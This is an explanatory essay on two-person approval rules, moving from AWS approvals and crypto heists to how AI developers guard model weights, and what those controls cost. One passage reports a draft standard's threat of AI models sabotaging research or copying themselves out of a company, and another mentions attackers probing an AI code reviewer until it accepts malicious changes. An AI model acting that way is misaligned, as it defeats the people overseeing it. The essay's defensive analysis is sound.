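| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.00003% |

Adding three spare approvers to a pair makes lockouts rare, but it also makes an attacker about nine times as likely to succeed, because any two of the five accounts are enough to approve a request. Requiring 3 of 5 approvers makes both lockouts and successful attacks less likely than requiring 2 of 2, but every request takes one more person's time. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and at least two approvals, and recommends requiring fewer approvals than there are approvers.

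These figures assume that the approvers still work at the company and read their email. AWS's system is partly meant for emergencies, such as reaching protected backups when an attacker has taken over a company's main account, and an approver who has left can't help then. AWS's *Team health for Multi-party approval* treats it as a warning sign if an approver hasn't responded to a request in the last 90 days. Since March 2026, customers can also send a test request to see who answers, as described in AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026). The test doesn't show whether approvers would refuse a bad request, but a company could use the same drill to check that too.

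The rule must also cover changes to the approval group itself. An administrator who could quietly add two friends to the group, or lower M to one, could get a request approved without deceiving anybody. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* explains that once a group is active, any change to it needs the group's own approval. But the administrators who manage a company's user accounts were still able to reset an approver's login and vote in that person's name. In February 2026 AWS began requiring a one-time code, emailed to the approver, before it counts a vote (AWS, 2026). This closes the bypass unless the same administrator can also read the approver's email, which is quite likely in a small company.

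### Emergency access

Any approval system needs a bypass, because the system itself can break. If a faulty update makes it reject every request, the engineers who could fix it are locked out too. Engineers call the bypass "breakglass", after fire alarms behind glass.

Google's most critical services require a colleague's approval even for emergency access. The exception is a lockout, when one person may connect alone, using keys kept offline in tamper-resistant hardware. The system records the whole session. Barrett and colleagues add that very few people should be able to use emergency "breakglass" access, and that teams should test it regularly. For some systems, they would allow it only from specific rooms with extra physical security.

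When an engineer uses emergency powers alone, nobody else approves the action beforehand, so a later review is the only second check. Google often assigns this review to the engineer's own team, which might go through the past week's overrides at its regular meeting. Teammates know the work and can notice when someone keeps using emergency access to open something the job doesn't require. But they may also be friends with the engineer, and Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become rubber stamps. The records may also be incomplete, since a knowledgeable insider can evade many of the tools that log what people type.

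Reviewing overrides works only if they are rare, because a team that can properly discuss two a week would only glance at forty. An override may also reveal a routine job that lacks a safe tool. Google uses its reviews to identify missing tools and build them, so that fewer people need special access.

Google describes such access to its most sensitive systems as "exceedingly rare" but gives no number. Neither Google nor AWS appears to have published how long approvals take, how many requests approvers refuse or how often people use an override. AWS sends each customer a monthly count of requests, responses and expired requests, so many companies could calculate some of these figures themselves. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for approval can hurt productivity but don't measure the effect.

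### How Bybit's signers approved the theft

Bybit kept much of its customers' cryptocurrency in a "cold wallet", whose signing keys stay offline. A program on the Ethereum network controlled the coins and would act only on an instruction with at least three valid signatures from Bybit's authorized staff, one more than a two-person rule requires. Unlike the AWS system, it had no account administrator who could cast the votes, because each signer held a separate key.

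The signers prepared and reviewed transfers on a web page run by another company, Safe. The fullest official account of the theft comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that monitors North Korea's compliance with United Nations sanctions. The MSMT reports that in early February 2025 North Korean hackers tricked a Safe developer into running malicious code, probably by posing as recruiters with a pre-employment test, and then used the developer's computer to get into the cloud account behind Safe's web page. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that they got past the account's multi-factor authentication with stolen session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in.

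The hackers then altered the page so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. On 21 February Bybit's signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the hackers control of the cold wallet, and the hackers emptied it. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, Ethereum's currency. Five days after the theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed it to North Korea. By September, according to the MSMT, the thieves had converted all the money into ordinary currency.

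The investigations agree that the break-in happened at Safe. Bybit hired the security firm Sygnia, which traced the attack to Safe's systems and had found no compromise of Bybit's own, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Safe hired another firm, Mandiant. Safe's preliminary findings were that the hackers had compromised the web page but not the program holding the coins, according to Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack*. Bybit has since completed a full analysis but won't publish it because its chief technology officer doesn't want hackers to learn so much about its systems, according to FintecDaily's *加密交易所Bybit拒绝公布针对14亿美元黑客事件的完整报告* (2026).

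Bybit was partly at fault, although the same officer says it made no mistake. Each signer approved the transaction on a small hardware device that holds the key, and could have checked it there. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said they approved it without verifying the full details on the device. Those details were hard to read. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such devices can display and found strings of code in which the false transaction looked much like a genuine one. Bybit had also made an unusual transfer of a similar form in January, so even a signer who spotted the difference might have thought it was normal. But Bybit chose a wallet with more functions than it needed, and a simpler one could have shown its signers a plain description.

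This was a failed check, because the thieves needed the signatures and got them from honest people.

### More signers or more screens

Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of deceiving any one signer. If each signer has a separate source of information, the chance of deceiving all three is 0.05³, or about 0.01 percent. If all three rely on one web page, and the attacker has a 5 percent chance of altering it, the chance of deceiving all three is 5 percent, which is 400 times higher, and it would still be 5 percent with ten signers.

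If the signers also have a second display that the attacker must alter separately, again with a 5 percent chance of success, and they always compare the two, the attacker succeeds 0.25 percent of the time. If all of them skip the comparison one time in five, that rises to 1.2 percent. Approvers therefore need a second, independent view of the request, and they need to be able to read it and be in the habit of doing so. Bybit's hardware devices may have met the first condition, but they didn't fully meet the second.

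Adding approvers from another organization doesn't solve this either. In July 2024 the same North Korean group stole about $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX, which required three signatures from its own staff and one from Liminal, a company that helped it run the wallet. An investigation found no sign that hackers had broken into the three WazirX devices. Researchers suspect the hackers altered the request without changing what the signers saw, and the MSMT lists Liminal among the providers the hackers compromised.

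The security firm Trail of Bits proposes several remedies in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), though it assessed Bybit from outside and says some of its assumptions may be wrong. Signers could run a separate checking program on another secure computer and compare its result with the code on their hardware device, character by character. This costs little money, but signers may come to skip it, as the crews at Minot skipped their inspections. A company could also delay large transfers to give someone time to notice a wrong one. Waiting a day matters little for a planned transfer, but it could be a serious problem during a rush of withdrawals. The delay would also have to cover changes to the wallet's rules, because the Bybit thieves changed those first.

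Rivas and colleagues suggest having software compare each transaction with a list of what the company normally does. Repetition wouldn't make the software less attentive, and it should easily flag a transaction that hands control of the wallet to a stranger. Someone has to maintain the list, however, and an attacker who can edit it could make a malicious transaction pass as normal. Readable screens would help the human signers. In June 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, set out standards for such screens, as NewsBTC's *Ethereum Foundation Details Clear Signing Wallet Standards to Combat Phishing* (2026) reports. The standards will protect people only if wallet makers adopt them and the transaction descriptions are accurate.

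Google had identified a related weakness in its own approvals. Barrett and colleagues point out that approvers in a large organization tend to use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several. Giving each person a second, locked-down computer would help, but in their experience this is expensive and hard to sustain once managers lose interest. They recommend showing the most dangerous requests again on the requester's phone, which is easier to lock down, and requiring confirmation there. Like two-factor authentication, this doesn't stop a dishonest requester, so a second person still has to approve.

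The concern about shared computers looks well founded after the theft from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. FintecDaily reports that the breach affected about $6.34 billion in assets and that the FBI blames the group that robbed Bybit. Binance says that one engineer downloaded a malicious "assignment" during a fake job interview, and that the attackers then used the company's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two engineers who worked on its wallets.

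## What AI developers and security standards require

Anyone could watch Bybit's stolen coins move across a public ledger, but a developer may not notice the theft of its model weights. The thief takes a copy and leaves the original files in place, as John Walker did when he photographed the Navy's key lists. The Navy could protect its later messages by replacing a stolen key, but a stolen model keeps working for as long as the thief has computers to run it.

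Developers guard weights partly for commercial reasons, since training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and copying one costs almost nothing. Theft is also a safety risk. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that thieves could run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them or block dangerous requests. They could also retrain the model to stop refusing such requests.

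Customers of a closed model don't normally have direct access to its weights; they send text to the developer's servers and get text back. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the work that needs direct access includes training, running and fine-tuning a model, and studying its internal workings. Cloud companies also store and run copies for developers. The servers have to load the weights to answer customers, and nobody approves each load. A two-person rule therefore covers only access that people request, and an attacker who takes over the software that runs the model can bypass it.

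### Two-party control at Anthropic

In July 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in the post *Frontier Model Security* that two-party control should cover every system used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. An employee would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wrote that major technology companies already worked this way to defend against advanced attackers and insiders, and that it was adopting the practice itself. It suggested that governments could make two-party control a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers.

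Anthropic was using the two-person rule for model weights by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It applied these protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. The employee must also give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

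Anthropic gave a narrower purpose in 2025 than in 2023. It wrote that peer review made the compromise of "any one user account" less likely to expose the weights, and that temporary permissions left less activity to monitor for attacks. Peer review should work well against a thief with one stolen account. It is less certain to stop someone who has taken over two engineers' computers, as the attackers reportedly did in the October 2026 theft from Binance, unless the approver also has to do something malicious software can't imitate, such as touching a physical key.

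Anthropic didn't specify who may approve a request, whether the approver sees the commands or only the reason for them, or how often approvers refuse. Outsiders therefore can't estimate q, the chance that an honest approver fails to check.

Some of the other ASL-3 controls address ways to steal the weights without going through the approver. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the files are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and data can leave at ten megabytes a second, copying it out takes more than two days, and someone might notice in that time. Anthropic called its version of this control preliminary and expected to eventually set limits so low that even an attacker who controlled much of its network would struggle to finish before being detected.

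Another control requires extra reviews of some changes to sensitive code. Anthropic uses Claude to help with routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but an attacker can buy access to the same model and test malicious changes until it accepts one, so there is good reason to keep people reviewing the sensitive files.

Anthropic also said it still had work to do on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Such exceptions are normal in a new security program, but they mean that b, the chance that a bypass is open, was above zero at launch.

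### The insiders left out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the standard that the protections had to meet. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. It listed the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. A footnote defined "basic insider risk" as risk from employees with no access to systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated insider risk" as risk from those who had lasting access or could request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders and those working for a state out of scope.

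"Sophisticated" is a misleading word for this group because the definition does not depend on skill or planning. An engineer who steals on impulse counts as sophisticated if they could have requested access. Anthropic's standard therefore did not cover anyone who could make a request under two-party control. The control still applied to these people and might well have stopped one of them, but Anthropic could have met its standard even if the control never stopped any.

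Anthropic called the change a minor revision in a note. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected the day after Opus 4 came out that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. He doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had this kind of access or what counted as a system that processes weights.

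The risk of insider theft depends heavily on how many employees can request access to the weights. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal them. If 20 employees can request access, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 2 percent. If 400 can, it is 33 percent.

In its announcement of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. It is better for a company to admit that it can't yet promise to stop a threat than to promise and fail. The policy put well-resourced state programs and about ten other highly capable groups out of scope because the model should not add much to the harm they could already do. But that argument doesn't justify leaving out insiders, because if a resentful engineer posted the weights online, every criminal or terrorist group on the in-scope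 list could download them.

### Version 3 and the November pause

Anthropic has since replaced that policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and deals with the old safety levels in an appendix. The 2025 footnote therefore shows what the company promised for Opus 4, but isn't a reliable guide to what it requires now.

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes risk reports and puts its security plans in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The stated aim of these plans is to prevent theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. Anthropic moves goals it has completed or meaningfully changed to a public archive, *Previous goals*, so readers can see what it dropped.

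In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi read the new policy as leaving almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model, and asked why the roadmap's contents weren't in the policy. A similar worry applies to weight security, because a goal on a roadmap is easier to postpone than a commitment in the policy. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to delete the weights if it could neither meet the ASL-3 security standard nor find an adequate interim measure.

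Anthropic has nevertheless delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026. The main reason was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. According to the paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay. Amodei could extend it if progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

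By then, Anthropic had protected its weights with two-party control for at least 18 months, but it judged that its security and alignment together still fell short of what the next model needed. This suggests that the company regards the control as one part of a defense that has to grow as its models become more valuable to steal. It isn't evidence that the control had failed.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's so they can check its safety work. If any of them can request the weights, the two-party rule should cover them too.

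### Other developers

OpenAI wrote in a June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party and expired after a set time. It was also using its own models to suggest the narrowest role that would let an employee do a task, which should make access requests easier to judge.

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included a security level called "disallowed unilateral access". At that level, the company would change its tools so that nobody outside the core research team could access a model's raw weights alone, with exceptions for business needs. This was a plan for future models, so it doesn't show which controls were in use at the time. It also exempted the core team, which had the best opportunity to copy the weights, much as Anthropic's standard excluded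 the people with access. In 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its own levels with RAND's.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) lets only a small number of experts access the company's riskiest models, but doesn't require a second person's approval. Restricting access can't protect the weights of the many Llama models that Meta has published. The *Risk Management Framework* (2025) of xAI, now part of SpaceX, states that the company's security is good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. It doesn't describe a two-person rule either.

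Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their leading models. They don't appear to have published any two-person rule for the weights they keep private, including those of models awaiting release.

Some of these companies may have such controls but not disclose them, to avoid helping attackers. But the public can't hold a company to a rule it hasn't announced, and even the announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI give no figures on exceptions or refusals.

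### Laws, pledges and audits

No law in the United States or the European Union specifically requires two people to approve access to model weights. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. One way developers can comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which calls for background checks on people who could access unreleased weights but lets companies decide whether access needs a second approval.

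California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties". Developers must therefore address insiders, but they can choose which controls to use. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its published framework, so a two-person rule would be legally enforceable once a company included it. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to describe their controls vaguely.

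NIST's catalogue of safeguards includes dual authorization, but each organization defines which actions need it. A developer could require it for deleting backups but not for copying weights.

The White House has relied on voluntary pledges. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights, according to ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The full text of the pledge also called for limiting access to people whose jobs required it, but it would allow those people to work alone. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

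In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the controls are for monitoring what models can do and whether they are aligned, and for making sure they don't hack other systems. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Neither account mentions a rule on which employees may access model weights.

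The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could include two-party control of weights in those standards, and an auditor could then test it as the Inspector General tested the NSA's locked rooms. But the commitments remain voluntary and include no date for the auditors to finish.

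A federal process for reviewing new models may do more to restrict access. The government hasn't published its framework, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes its reported terms. During a 30-day review, submitted models would be kept in high-security environments that log access in detail, and companies' employees would have limited access to them. Logging would help trace a theft, and limiting access would leave fewer people able to commit one, but neither amounts to a two-person rule.

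### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. This is the most influential scale for weight security.

| Level | Attackers | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
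| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's third security level, SL3, includes protection against insiders, even those with access to the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 has a similar name but different requirements. A company could meet ASL-3 as Anthropic defined it in 2025 and still fall short of SL3 because it isn't protected against the employees a two-person rule is meant to restrain.

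RAND's main recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and authorizing fewer people to access them. Like the Navy's move to electronic keys, these measures lower the risk even before a second person is required. RAND also recommends an insider-threat program and hardening the interfaces through which staff use a model, so that they can run experiments on it without being able to copy it.

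### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is working out how a developer could reach RAND's highest security level. It wants companies to be able to get there within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft of March 2026 is voluntary. Security chiefs and engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

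The draft builds on NIST's dual authorization control. Each organization still decides which actions need two approvals, but Thiergart and colleagues tell it to focus on operations involving its most sensitive models and the cryptographic keys that protect them. They suggest enforcing the rule through either approval software or cryptographic split knowledge. Split knowledge protects better against someone who has taken over the approval server, because the server alone doesn't hold the whole secret.

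At least one of the two people in any operation on weights must be a custodian, someone with the highest of five levels of vetting. Custodians fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. The company interviews them and their references, monitors them intensively and screens them again every 13 months. They also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

This requirement makes it much harder for an ordinary employee to find an accomplice. In the earlier example, where 400 people could request access, a dishonest employee has about a 33 percent chance of having at least one willing colleague among the other 399. Suppose instead that the partner must be one of 20 custodians, and that better vetting has cut each one's chance of being willing to 1 in 10,000. The chance that any of them is willing falls to 0.2 percent. However, a dishonest custodian already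 satisfies the requirement and could work with any of the 400. A company worried about this could require two custodians, or have software choose the second person.

The draft also requires two-person integrity (TPI) in "Red Zones", the shielded areas that house the protected network. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and only custodians may enter unescorted. A custodian must continuously escort everyone else, and what they do must be logged. The Air Force is stricter, requiring a full two-person team to escort visitors in its no-lone zones.

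Red Zones would extend well beyond the server rooms, because any computer that can reach protected information over the network must be in one, including computers in a company's city offices. Researchers who work at those computers would therefore need either the highest vetting or a constant escort. This could turn a small group of custodians into a large one, which would reduce the benefit of having few potential accomplices.

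The draft would make the second person's job easier in one respect. It forbids people to write and run code interactively in the enclaves where software has direct access to the weights. All code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there. An approver could then review a finished program, whereas a partner at the NSA would have had to follow an administrator's commands as they were typed. The dual authorization control specifies how thoroughly a company must vet the custodian, but it doesn't require either person to be able to recognize a wrong act.

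AI models could also be insiders. The draft includes in its threat model AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, but leaves measures specific to them to later versions. Those versions will need to specify whether an AI agent may request access to weights and whether one may ever count as the second party.

The first open question on the draft's list is whether private companies can vet people well enough. A company can use only lawful sources, and can't search a government's intelligence files for a candidate's foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a reason to insist on dual authorization, since a second person limits the damage from a bad hire. This is correct but incomplete, because weak vetting also makes the pairs less reliable. In the earlier example of nuclear screening, removing nine out of ten willing candidates left a 1 in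 100 million chance that both partners were willing. Removing only half would leave a 1 in 4 million chance, 25 times as high.

Both figures depend on the same assumption of independence that failed at Malmstrom. A state with a billion dollars to spend would try to recruit or place both partners. The draft therefore suggests that developers may need the government's help with vetting, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

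## What the rule would cost and prevent for model weights

Counting warheads reveals a theft, and the Navy could replace a stolen key, but neither remedy works for model weights. Weights are also stored on many more machines than a key list was. RAND (2024) lists five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research, the company's own use of the model, the public service, and installations that another organization runs. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights.

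The biggest difference is that people handled warheads and key tapes, whereas software reads model weights all day. Suppose that 1,000 servers each load a model once a day. If each load took 20 minutes of staff time to approve, the 365,000 approvals a year would occupy about 60 full-time people. Once a model has loaded, its chips read the weights repeatedly to answer customers' requests, and no pair of people could monitor those reads.

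Model weights are easier to protect than keys because they are larger. A sailor could photograph a key list in seconds, but a leading model fills terabytes of storage.

### Which operations need two people

A two-person rule suits decisions that a person makes about the weights, and most of these decisions are rare. The frequencies in this table are guesses, and a developer would have to replace them with its own counts.

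| Operation | How often people need it | Suitable form of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting a full copy, for instance to a new data center | A few times a year | Approval by several people, one of them senior |
| Decrypting weights outside the normal service | A few times a year | Split knowledge of the key |
| Changing who has access, who may approve, or how much data may leave | Weekly | Dual authorization, with an approver from another team |
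| Entering the machine hall | Weekly | Two people present |
| Changing a program that reads the weights | Daily | Review by a second person before the program can run |
| Research on the weights | Daily | Restricted tools, with approval for exceptions |
| Training and serving | Constantly | No approval for each read, but two people approve the program |

RAND recommends something close to the first row for its third security level. Several people, including an executive such as the head of information security, would have to approve each full copy, and no more than 20 people could make one. RAND also wants at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. It warns that this protection fails if an engineer can force a change through or edit the files by another route.

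Research is the hardest work to put under the two-person rule. Many of the tools researchers use to debug a model or study its inner workings give them the full weights, and approving each experiment wouldn't solve this. RAND gives the example of a trivial-looking function that reads a single weight. Someone who runs it enough times gets the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues describe the general problem, in which someone combines individually authorized operations, and write that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. An approver who sees one request at a time would probably miss such a theft, however carefully they read.

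Restricting the tools makes more sense, and RAND suggests several ways to do it. Researchers could send inputs to the model and get back its outputs and the signals they need for further training, without reading the weights. Or they could run any code on a machine that lets out very little data. For the most flexible work, they could use a computer in a sealed room with no outside connections, where guards would stop anyone from bringing electronic storage in or out.

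### An illustrative budget

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published what its approval system costs, so the figures here are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Handling requests | 20,000 requests, 20 minutes of combined staff time each, $200 an hour | $1.33 million |
| One extra post, staffed around the clock | Five people at $250,000 each | $1.25 million |
| Building and maintaining the software | Four engineers at $400,000 each | $1.6 million |
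| Waiting for approval | Half an hour lost on one request in four, at $200 an hour | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $4.7 million |

A few of these inputs can be checked against published figures. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, even with limits on output. If they made all 20,000 requests, each would make 200 a year, or nearly one every working day, which seems high if one approval covers a day's work. The nurses in Westbrook's study took 6.4 minutes for a double check. At that speed, approving the requests would cost only about $430,000, but an approver who has to understand a program will need longer than a nurse checking a syringe. Five people for the post is about right, since staff take holidays.

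The total also looks small compared with what developers already spend on security. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, and that it had added more than 100 controls, including two-party control. A company of 2,000 people with the same share would have 104 people in such roles. The budget above pays for the equivalent of about 12 people, not counting the time lost to waiting.

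A developer whose weights sit in ten data centers could need ten extra posts, which would come to $12.5 million. But most machine halls don't need anyone inside at night. If a hall stays locked and two people go in together only when something breaks, the developer pays for those visits and can do without most of the posts.

Slower research could cost more than everything else in the budget. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, including the computers. Slowing that work by 0.1 percent would cost another $10 million, and slowing it by 1 percent would cost $100 million. Nobody seems to have measured the real effect. Thiergart argued that the extreme compartmentalization of secret US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical. That is probably true, but keeping researchers from knowing about one another's work is a far heavier burden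 than requiring a second approval before an export.

### The gross disproportion test

British safety law requires a company to adopt a safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, this test comes from court rulings, notably *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. The test has no legal force for model weights, but it suits them because it favours safety without requiring every possible precaution.

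No court has said how large a disproportion has to be before it counts as gross. Britain's nuclear inspectors work from *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. It quotes rules of thumb that a former head of the Health and Safety Executive offered at a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, the cost of a safeguard could be up to three times the benefit before a company might refuse it. For risks to the public, the factor was about two when the risk was low and around ten when it was higher. Lost profit counts as a cost, but a company can't refuse a safeguard on the grounds that it can't afford it.

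Let C be the yearly cost of the safeguard, L the loss from a theft, F the factor, and d the amount by which the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a theft. The company must adopt the safeguard unless C is greater than F × L × d. The smallest cut that justifies the cost is therefore

d = C ÷ (F × L)

The request system alone costs $1.33 million a year. If the loss is $1 billion and the factor is 3, d is 1.33 million ÷ 3 billion, or 0.00044. The system passes if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least about 0.044 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.956 percent.

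How much the rule lowers that chance depends on how often the rule fails. If p is the yearly chance of a theft without the rule, the failure formula gives a reduction of p × (1 − b)(1 − r)(1 − q), where b, r and q are the chances of a bypass, collusion and a failed check. The next table keeps r at 0.001 and q at 0.2 and varies the rest. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions like this, especially if they want to use the result to reject a safeguard.

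| Yearly cost | Loss | Factor | b | Cut needed, in percentage points | Rule passes if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.33 million | $1 billion | 3 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.06% |
| $1.33 million | $1 billion | 3 | 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.56% |
| $4.7 million | $1 billion | 3 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.22% |
| $4.7 million | $1 billion | 3 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 2.0% |
| $4.7 million | $1 billion | 10 | 0.9 | 0.047 | 0.59% |
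| $4.7 million | $10 billion | 3 | 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.20% |
| $105 million | $1 billion | 3 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 4.9% |
| $105 million | $1 billion | 3 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 44% |

The last two rows add a 1 percent slowdown in research. With that slowdown and a high bypass rate, the rule fails the test unless the annual chance of a theft approaches 50 percent. Without the slowdown, it passes at fairly low levels of risk, even when nine in ten attempts can bypass it.

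The true value of p is unknown. RAND counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. Its sources describe leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model that came to light in 2024. Both models leaked through outsiders who had been given the weights by the developer, so a rule covering the developer's own staff would not have prevented the leaks. No theft of closed weights by an insider at a leading developer appears to be public. If ten developers had each gone four years without such a theft, the annual risk per developer could still be as high as 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5 percent, by the rule of thumb for zero events. The range from zero to 7.5 percent covers every row of the table except the last, and it doesn't account for thefts that nobody noticed.

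The bypass rate is also uncertain, but it is probably high for outside attackers. RAND lists 38 ways to try to steal weights, in nine groups. A second approver should help when someone bribes an employee or steals a password, but does little against a flaw in the software that serves the model, a compromised supplier, or a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. The list isn't enough to estimate b, because some of these attacks are much more common than others. An angry employee acting on impulse may well make an ordinary request, while a foreign intelligence service would first look for a way around the approver.

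The loss, L, is harder to estimate than either. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, but a developer still has its model after a theft. It loses sales, and the thief's use of the model may harm other people. ONR normally expects a nuclear site to count harm outside the site, and a developer that counted only its own lost sales would understate L.

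Some people fear losses far beyond $10 billion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. It suggests that the British principle eases this difficulty. It's hard to see how its arithmetic could, because an infinite loss would make every safeguard compulsory, even one that cut the risk by only a trillionth. A developer has to either choose a finite loss and defend it or argue mainly in words.

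In its guide, ONR treats the test as mostly a matter of judgment, so a calculation can support the argument but can't replace it. A company also can't use a calculation to reject established good practice unless its alternative is at least as good. This restriction may be the most useful part of the British approach for AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they require a second person's approval for access to weights, and Google has long done something similar for sensitive data. If that counts as good practice, a rival that skips it should have to show that it has something equally good, which doesn't require knowing p.

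*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discussed applying this test to AI as one way to set limits on risk. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly base their limits on what a model can do, not on how likely and how severe the harm would be. They therefore have little reason to produce the numbers required for the calculation.

### Shorter lists, narrower exits and sealed chips

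A developer could spend the same money on other safeguards, and the simplest is to authorize fewer people. If b is 0.5, pairing lets through about 60 percent of attempts. Cutting the list of authorized people from 100 to 60 would reduce the risk from those people by about as much without requiring approvals, and it would leave fewer accounts for an outsider to take over. However, 40 people would lose access. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such cuts. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorized people falls to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Good restricted tools would settle part of the disagreement, because someone who can run an experiment without reading the weights doesn't need to be on the list.

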